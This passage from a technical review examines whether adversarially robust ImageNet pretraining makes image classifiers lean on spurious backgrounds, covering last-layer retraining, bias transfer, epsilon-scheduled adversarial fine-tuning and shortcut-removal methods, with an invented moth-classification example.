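Some scene information is lost, however. Accuracy on SUN397 still falls by almost eight points with frozen features. In full-network transfer it falls from 62.24% to 58.40%, a larger loss than on Birdsnap (73.38% to 71.05%). Both tasks also require much finer distinctions than Waterbirds. Telling a gull from a sparrow takes less detail than telling two sparrow species apart, and telling a lake from a forest takes less than sorting photographs into 397 kinds of scene. Even a large budget may leave enough of the bird's outline to separate waterbirds from landbirds.

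A more serious difficulty is that both L2 networks trained at the smallest budget, ε = 0.25, already had a larger gap than their standard baselines. But ResNet-50's accuracy on Birdsnap with frozen features barely changes between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, so a network trained at ε = 0.25 has probably lost almost no useful detail about birds. Something else must have widened its gap. Chance is one possible explanation, as it was on ImageNet-9.

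The L-infinity networks don't fully fit the lost-detail explanation either. Their ImageNet accuracy is similar to that of the L2 networks, so they have probably lost about as much information about objects. Yet four of the ten had no larger a gap on Waterbirds than the standard network. This may be because an L-infinity attacker can alter the whole background without limiting how much it can change the bird, so L-infinity training weakens both signals. That explanation relies on the main idea of the linear theory, in which L2 training encourages a model to spread its weight over core and spurious features. Most plausibly, both mechanisms operate, and lost detail matters mainly at large budgets.

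### Core features that the final layer neglects

A network can misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds even if its features describe the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and testing them on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Background matches bird in training | Test on ordinary Waterbirds | Test on grey backgrounds |
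|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds against a grey background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like, but its predictions depended more on the background than on the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a repair that takes little compute. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its final layer, and fit a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so it can drop unnecessary features. They fit it on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

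On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to detect blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Both results are close to those of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the network to reduce its loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the whole training set.

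Refitting the last layer works only if the frozen features contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it failed on artificial images that placed a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features, though they could when the correlation was 99%. The same limit appears with texture. Refitting the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Adversarial training raised shape bias far more than refitting did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, so it probably changes the features and not only how the last layer weighs them.

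Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to measure feature quality. On Waterbirds, a network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% after ordinary training. After they refitted each network's last layer on balanced data, the figures were 90.0% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO had improved the last layer but hardly improved the features. Pretraining made a much larger difference. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with only a new last layer fitted to balanced Waterbirds data, and ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on more data, reached 94%.

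Pretrained features do so well on Waterbirds that Izmailov and colleagues warn against using it as the main measure of feature learning. But it is useful for evaluating robust pretraining, because the result depends almost entirely on the pretrained features. Their ResNet-50 comparison covers ordinary supervised pretraining and three methods that need no labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins), but not adversarial pretraining.

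One of their side results resembles the lost-detail idea. On Waterbirds, random erasing, which blanks out a block of each training image, made the bird type harder to recover from the features. They suggest that a block often covers the whole bird but rarely the whole background, which pushes the network towards the background. The features predicted the background slightly better than after training on unaltered images (91.8% against 91.4%), but this difference is within the variation between runs.

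Moayeri and colleagues trained their linear layers on the usual unbalanced data, so their test measures how much the layer uses the background, not whether the same features would let it use the background less. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the balance of this data matters. Retraining the last layer on fresh images helped when those images had a better balance of groups than the original training set, but not when they had the same balance. The experiments did not support the team's initial suspicion that retraining helps because a network maps its training images, but not new ones, into tight clusters.

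Balanced layers could also test the lost-detail explanation. For each budget, one would fit two layers on frozen features and balanced data, one to predict the bird type and the other to predict the background. If the explanation is right, accuracy on bird type should fall faster than accuracy on background as ε rises. If a network trained at ε = 3 or 5 still separated the birds about as well as a standard network, its features would have lost nothing that matters for this task, and the explanation would be wrong. The larger gap would then have to come from how the ordinary final layer weighs the two signals.

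Even if the first accuracy drops, the detail may remain in earlier layers of the network. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) points out that a network can discard useful features before its last layer, and it fits the new classifier to features selected from all layers. If such a classifier recovered the lost accuracy in a robust network, earlier layers would still hold the detail, and someone adapting the network could use it without fine-tuning all the weights.

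### How a pretrained model's biases reach a new task

On Waterbirds, the downstream data themselves reward the use of backgrounds. A bias can also come entirely from pretraining and persist in a task that gives no reason for it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain how with a linear classifier. Suppose it starts from pretrained weights w and learns from target examples x with labels y of 0 or 1. For one example, the gradient of the logistic loss is

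( σ(w · x) − y ) · x

where σ turns a score into a probability. This is a multiple of x, so every training step adds or subtracts some amount of a target example. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the target examples, no step changes w · v, and the classifier remains exactly as sensitive to v as it was after pretraining.

For instance, let the pretrained weights be 1 and 2, and let the second input be zero in every target image. Training can change the first weight, but the second stays at 2. If the second input later takes the value 1, the score rises by 2, although the target data gave no evidence that this input was relevant. When there are fewer target images than input dimensions, there is always a direction in which every target image is zero. Weight decay, which the argument leaves out, would gradually shrink the unused weight.

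To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures without changing any labels. They trained ResNet-18s on the altered dataset, adapted them to other tasks, and then counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image caused an error. In another experiment, they pretrained networks to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, using 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The table summarises the results.

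| Bias from pretraining | Weights updated | Target data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | last layer | no squares | bias transfers |
| Yellow square | all | no squares | bias transfers, but less |
| Yellow square | last layer | squares spread evenly over classes | some bias remains |
| Yellow square | all | squares spread evenly over classes | bias disappears |
| Men look old | last layer or all | women only, balanced by age | bias transfers |
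| Men look old | last layer | men and women, balanced by age | bias remains |

Balanced target data removed the square's influence only when the whole network could change, probably because a frozen network may respond to the square with some of the same features it uses for real objects. If the square shifts the features by a vector s, it has no effect on the output of a new layer with weights u only when u · s = 0. When s points in nearly the same direction as the difference between dog and cat features, no layer can meet this condition and still separate dogs from cats well, but full fine-tuning can change s.

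The amount of transfer did not depend on the share of pretraining images that contained the square, even when that share was small. The effect in full-network transfer may be specific to small networks, since other architectures adapted to CIFAR-10 this way were less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18. Ordinary ImageNet pretraining also leaves biases. When Salman, Jain and colleagues added a chain-link pattern or a yellow disc resembling a tennis ball to images, networks adapted from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 changed their predictions in both modes of transfer, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not.

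Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They always updated all the weights of a ResNet-50. To create a strong bias, they pretrained one network to classify gender in CelebA, and compared it with three controls pretrained to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They finetuned each network on 11 other attributes with 1,024 images and measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. The gender network was more biased than all three controls on only four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

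Bias was more likely to carry over when gender correlated strongly with the attribute and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. Pretraining had less influence when there were more target images. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. Wang and Russakovsky set up the eye-bag task so that women made up 20% of the positive examples, then fine-tuned a network pretrained without labels using MoCo. Raising the share of women to 30% reduced the difference in false positives from 0.46 to 0.27, with no loss in the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Raising it to 40% reduced the difference to 0.05 but lowered the area from 0.88 to 0.85. Reweighting the existing images, which requires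 no new data, brought smaller improvements.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman, Jain and colleagues to frozen layers. Freezing explains the result for evenly spread yellow squares, but not the cases in which bias survived full fine-tuning. In those cases, the target data contained no squares or no men, so the network could not learn from them that the cue was irrelevant. Fine-tuning seems to overwrite a bias when all the weights can change and the target data include enough examples that contradict it.

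Last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds, even though the rest of the network is frozen, because the features there keep bird and background largely separate. Whether robust features also do so is an open question. Salman, Jain and colleagues trained their source models with the ordinary loss, and none of the pretrained networks that Wang and Russakovsky describe is adversarially trained. Their results therefore only suggest that a robust network's greater use of backgrounds would persist most strongly in fixed-feature transfer. If every downstream photograph had the same plain background, test images of the same kind would not reveal this risk.

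Adversarial training would probably not have prevented the planted bias, because hiding even a bright yellow square 10 pixels wide usually takes a much larger perturbation than a budget of 3 allows.

### Benchmarks without a robust backbone

No published study appears to have measured how robust ImageNet models handle shortcuts on CelebA or medical images. The closest work addresses other questions. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) applies adversarial training to CelebA and measures fairness under attack, so it does not show what robust pretraining would do. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) uses a version of Waterbirds and starts from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, but pastes the birds onto random backgrounds, which removes the shortcut. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) examines hospital watermarks on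 chest X-rays, but compares ordinary supervised networks with networks trained jointly on images and text.

CelebA would be particularly informative because its core feature, blond hair, is a large area of roughly uniform colour. If the hair covers 5,000 pixels and differs from dark hair by 0.3 in each colour channel, the L2 difference is about 37, far larger than any perturbation budget in these studies. If lost detail is the main cause, reliance on gender should therefore increase little or not at all, whereas the spreading of weights under L2 training could still increase it. A rise as large as the one on Waterbirds would be strong evidence against lost detail as the main cause. The dataset is also large, with 162,770 training images, although only 1,387 show blond men.

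Chest X-rays could show the opposite pattern. Suppose a hospital marker covers 20 by 20 pixels and stands out by 200 brightness steps, while a faint sign of disease covers 50 by 50 pixels and differs from healthy tissue by 10 steps. After conversion to three colour channels, the L2 sizes are about 27 for the marker and 3.4 for the sign of disease. At ε = 3, an attacker could make healthy and diseased tissue look the same but could not hide the marker. Robust pretraining might then make the network more likely to rely on the marker as a shortcut. These sizes are illustrative, and ImageNet pretraining does not teach a network about either cue, so the effect could be much smaller.

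Chest X-rays also show that refitting a last layer is not always enough. Izmailov and colleagues studied images of collapsed lungs, in which the diagnosis can often be inferred from a chest drain used in treatment. They found it hard to improve on the ordinary final layer, unlike on Waterbirds.

Even the Waterbirds evidence does not cover the smallest budgets or full fine-tuning, the cases that matter most to many users. The small drop on Birdsnap indicates that lost detail should widen the gap much less when all the weights can change. But in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network still relied on the background after full fine-tuning, and there is little reason to expect a robust starting point to fix that.

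## Choosing a budget and testing for shortcuts

The best perturbation budget depends on the dataset, the architecture and the mode of transfer, so published results can only narrow the choice of a pretrained network. Anyone with labelled images from the new task can test the public networks directly. Testing is simplest when attacks are not a concern and training can use unaltered images.

### Resolution and the sweep

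The native resolution of the target images is the best guide to a starting budget. Budgets of 1 to 3 worked best on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while budgets of 1 or less worked best on most full-resolution datasets. File size can be misleading because a large file may hold an enlarged crop of a distant object. One check is to shrink the images to a quarter of their width, enlarge them again, and retrain the final layer of a standard network on the blurred copies. If accuracy barely changes, either the images lack fine detail or the task does not need it, so a larger budget is less likely to destroy useful information.

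The sweep should include ε = 0, since a standard network is sometimes best. A first pass might use 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, followed by the budgets on either side of the best one. If the networks are frozen and the training images are not randomly altered, each network needs to process every image only once. The remaining work is to train a linear layer on the stored features.

The public release has only one network per architecture and budget, so neighbouring budgets can serve as rough repeats. A budget whose neighbours also do well is a safer choice than an isolated peak, and a similar curve on a second architecture makes it safer still.

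One would choose the budget on validation images, then retrain the final layers of the chosen network and the standard one with fresh seeds and report their test accuracy, so that a lucky result in the sweep doesn't bias the final comparison. The standard network should get as much tuning of learning rates and other settings as the robust ones.

### An invented example

Suppose a museum wants to tell two moth species apart in photographs. In this invented example, species A usually rests on bark and species B on leaves. The 2,000 validation images contain 900 of each species on its usual background and 100 on the other. With frozen features, the sweep gives these accuracies in per cent:

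| ε | A on bark | A on leaves | B on leaves | B on bark | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 78 | 90 | 76 | 89.15 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 78 | 91 | 74 | 89.95 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 72 | 94 | 68 | 92.05 | 68 |
| 3 | 91 | 60 | 90 | 54 | 87.15 | 54 |

The ε = 0.5 network has higher average accuracy, but the standard network has higher worst-group accuracy. The right choice depends on how often moths will appear on the unusual background once the museum uses the system. If that share is the same for both species, the standard network makes fewer errors overall once the share exceeds 36%. The museum might still prefer the standard network at a lower share if errors on unusual backgrounds are especially serious.

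The eight-point difference in worst-group accuracy is uncertain. With 100 images in the group, its standard error would be 6.3 points if the two networks made independent errors. Testing both networks on the same images usually reduces the standard error, and using 400 images instead of 100 would halve it. Extra photographs of moths on the unusual background are therefore more useful for validation than extra typical ones.

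Without background labels, one could select models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever species the network recognises less well. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) does this when group labels are missing. Here that criterion would pick the wrong model for anyone worried about backgrounds. Worst-class accuracy is 88.6% at ε = 0 and 91.4% at ε = 0.5, because typical images make up nine tenths of each class. Labelling the backgrounds of a few hundred validation images avoids this problem.

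### Similar accuracy and trainable weights

The ε = 3 network does badly on the worst group, but it is also less accurate on average. To test whether its lower average accuracy explains the worst-group result, the museum could train a smaller standard network that also averages about 87%. If that network scored 70% on its worst group, the robust network's 54% would need another explanation. Stopping a standard network's training early is a poor way to match average accuracy because it can itself sharply reduce worst-group accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds.

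The museum should then repeat the sweep with all the weights trainable. Average accuracy usually varies much less with ε in this case, and the ranking of budgets may change. Results from ImageNet cannot replace this test. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the weights of four L2-robust ResNet-50s for object detection on COCO. As the pretraining budget rose from 0.1 to 5, scores on unaltered images fell. The share of the score lost on corrupted images also fell, from 24.4% to 20.8%, whereas on ImageNet it had risen from 20.7% to 23.6%. They tested blur, noise and similar damage but not backgrounds, so the museum still needs to measure group accuracies after full fine-tuning.

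### When the model must resist attacks

If attackers might alter the downstream images, fine-tuning usually has to be adversarial too, because full fine-tuning on unaltered images can erase a network's robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning needs its own budget, which should be based on how much an attacker could change an image. Validation can still guide the pretraining budget.

Group accuracies matter here too, with and without an attack. The experiment with tinted CIFAR-10 images suggests that choosing a model by its average accuracy under attack could favour one that relies on a shortcut.

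Adversarial fine-tuning often works poorly from a standard pretrained network. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, studied six such networks on five datasets, using L-infinity budgets. With a fixed budget of 4/255 and 50 epochs of training, validation accuracy first passed 5% after about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning passed that level almost immediately.

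They argue that the adversarial objective distorts useful pretrained features before the network has adapted to the new task. Their loss curves fit this account. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on unaltered images but raised the adversarial loss, so the two objectives seem to conflict at first in a standard network. Longer delays also correlated with larger final drops in accuracy, at above 0.9. They leave open whether the delay is the only cause of these drops.

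Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the budget during training. If ε_g is the target budget and t the epoch, the schedule is:

- ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁
- ε(t) = ε_g · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε(t) = ε_g for t ≥ T₂

The budget's slope changes at two "hinges", T₁ and T₂, which Ngnawé and colleagues set at epochs 12 and 37. For a target of 4/255, the network trains on unaltered images for the first 12 epochs. The budget then rises, reaching 1.6/255 at epoch 22, and stays at the full 4/255 from epoch 37. They chose these epochs from measurements on Aircraft, the hardest case, and used them throughout.

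The table gives their results, in per cent, for a standard ResNet-50 at 4/255. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all attack budgets from 0 to the target.

| Dataset | Unaltered, fixed | Unaltered, scheduled | Attacked, fixed | Attacked, scheduled | Expected, fixed | Expected, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.40 | 53.10 | 2.90 | 11.10 | 4.56 | 29.40 |
| Cars | 4.20 | 70.00 | 2.90 | 19.30 | 3.49 | 43.44 |
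| CUB (birds) | 49.19 | 70.06 | 19.35 | 19.59 | 33.58 | 43.62 |
| Stanford Dogs | 57.05 | 69.11 | 19.80 | 15.94 | 37.73 | 41.11 |
| Caltech-256 | 67.47 | 76.55 | 40.02 | 34.74 | 53.74 | 55.67 |

Scheduling the budget greatly improves accuracy on Aircraft and Cars, where a fixed budget leaves it very low. With a Swin transformer, accuracy on unaltered Aircraft images rises from 7.7% to 73.8%, and accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 32.0%. Dogs also has fine-grained classes, but the fixed budget works much better there, so fine-grained classes alone do not explain the failures. The network may have already learned useful features from ImageNet's many dog breeds.

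Scheduling improved both expected robustness and accuracy on unaltered images in every case across all six networks. It improved accuracy under attack at the full budget less consistently. At 4/255, the fixed budget did better in 9 of 30 cases. At 8/255, it did better in 3 by the published figures, although Ngnawé and colleagues count 2. Even with scheduling, the ResNet-50 scored only 5.3% on Aircraft and 8.5% on Cars under attack at 8/255.

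The gradual rise is important. When Ngnawé and colleagues jumped straight from zero to the full budget, accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover unless the jump came very early. Drawing a random budget in each epoch also often failed. Increasing the budget linearly throughout training did nearly as well as the full schedule.

Scheduling is less necessary when training starts from a robust network. On Aircraft at 4/255, a robust ResNet-50 with a fixed budget reached 63.1% on unaltered images and 41.8% under attack, far better than the standard network with scheduling. Adding the schedule raised accuracy on unaltered images to 66.5% but lowered accuracy under attack to 36.2%. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that scheduling still improves the expected robustness of robust networks overall, though with exceptions such as a robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255, which fell from 62.22% to 57.07%.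 If accuracy at the full budget is the priority, a robust network with a fixed budget is the better default.

Adversarial fine-tuning can also reduce performance much more on other test sets than on the validation set. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that identify where a photograph was taken. Its method allowed a drop of at most five points on unaltered validation images, but the drop reached 17 to 24 points on test sets with large changes of season and lighting. Fine-tuning itself caused part of this, since a copy fine-tuned without attacks also lost 6.5 points on one of those sets. Comparing the model with such a copy shows how much of the drop is due to the attacks.

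### Robust pretraining against more data

The public L2 ResNets are old, and a newer standard network may be a better starting point even when robustness to attacks matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, covering 19 architectures, on six small datasets. It fine-tunes them all adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then measures accuracy on unaltered images, on images with common corruptions, and under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

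The study used both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which adds two terms:

loss on the unaltered image + β · (difference between predictions on the unaltered and altered image)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference, and β was 1. TRADES did better overall, especially with large networks.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-22k ranked first, with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and tests. The best robustly pretrained network, also a ConvNeXt-Base, ranked ninth with 55%. This comparison favours the standard network, because all the robust ones were pretrained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, which is much smaller than ImageNet-22k. The comparison is fairer for five architectures whose standard and robust versions were both pretrained on the 1,000-class dataset. The table shows their average accuracies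 in per cent, calculated from the published totals using the better of the two losses for each network.

| Architecture | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 39.3 |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 28.0 | 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 41.7 | 30.9 |

With the same pretraining images, robust pretraining helps two architectures a lot, hurts one a lot and makes little difference to the ConvNeXts. Pretraining recipes also differ within some of these pairs, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. More data and a better architecture can evidently outweigh robust pretraining when enough compute is available for long fine-tuning.

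The top three networks were all robustly pretrained when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when only the final layer was trained. Accuracy was much lower in both cases. With only the final layer trained, the top-ranked network, a robust DeiT-Small, averaged 30%. None of the tests broke a spurious correlation, so the ranking cannot show which network relies least on backgrounds.

### Constraints aimed at the shortcut

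A pixel budget limits the size of a change without regard to its meaning. Suppose a lake and a forest differ by 0.2 in each colour value over 40,000 pixels, an L2 distance of about 69. An attacker with that budget could instead change every colour value of a bird covering 10,000 pixels by 0.4, enough to destroy most of its markings. A uniform budget large enough to hide the background is therefore also large enough to damage the bird.

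A targeted constraint allows large changes to the shortcut and none to the core feature. In the earlier regression example, an L2 budget covering both the core feature C and the spurious feature S led the model to use both. If the attacker can change only S, the adversarial loss becomes

c₂·σ² + ( c₁σ + ε·|θ_S| )²

where θ_S is the weight on S. The core-only model has the smallest possible error σ and no weight on S, so it is the best model at every ε. The difficulty is finding out which changes affect only the shortcut.

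Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, look for shortcuts in a compressed description of the image. A network called a variational autoencoder turns each image into a list of numbers, ideally with each number controlling a separate property. Their method, SITAR, adds random noise to each number in proportion to vᵢ, the strength of its correlation with the label. It trains the classifier to stay correct and consistent despite the noise. For small noise of overall strength α, this adds a penalty of roughly

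α² · Σ vᵢ² · (sensitivity to number i)²

along with a term for curvature. Setting every vᵢ to 1 gives a uniform penalty. Pal and colleagues compared the two on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Uniform noise did not improve accuracy on the test, while targeted noise raised it from about 10% to between 65% and 70%. The best possible score from shape alone was about 75%.

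SITAR assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. That holds for the digits because Pal and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of them. But SITAR would also penalise a single number that captured the shape of a bird well. On Waterbirds without any mismatched training images, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 23.9% to 31.0%. With pretrained features and the usual training set, it reached 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. The usual training set includes mismatched birds, so the two results are not comparable.

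Zheng and colleagues instead search a trained network's features for directions that lead images of different classes to the same prediction. They then retrain the final layer to make those directions useless for predicting the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on the CheXpert chest X-rays. But the method also helped with random directions, so finding the shortcut accounts for only part of the gain.

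The most direct approach is to edit the suspected shortcut in the image. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trains networks on images with replaced backgrounds or removed watermarks and penalises changes in the networks' predictions. The table compares worst-group accuracies (%) from Alavi's experiments with ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object are spurious.

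| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | yes | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| ShortcutProbe | no | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Exact edits | no | 94.0 | 94.1 | not available |
| AI-generated edits | no | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits are possible on Waterbirds and UrbanCars because researchers built those images from separate parts. Ordinary photographs need generated edits, which did much worse. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check changed the background. Last-layer retraining is therefore the stronger option on all three datasets when group labels are available and exact edits are not.

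Mislabeled edits can also reduce accuracy. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training with background edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class and kept the original label. Anyone using generated edits should inspect a random sample by hand before training on them.

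Making a network ignore one shortcut can leave it more vulnerable to another. Suppose the bird adds 3 points to the correct class's score, and the background and watermark each add or subtract 2. An image with a helpful background and a misleading watermark scores 3, but only 1 once the network ignores the background. If both cues are misleading, ignoring the background raises the score from −1 to 1. Alavi observed this pattern in photographs. Background edits lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Every combination of suspected shortcuts therefore needs its own test group.

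None of these three studies reports using an adversarially pretrained network, so nobody knows how the repairs interact with the pretraining budget. It is safest to apply the same repair at every budget in the sweep before choosing a budget. In the moth example, refitting the final layers on balanced images could put the ε = 0.5 network ahead in every group if its features describe the moths better, but it would stay behind on the unusual backgrounds if its features mix moth and background too closely for a linear layer to separate.
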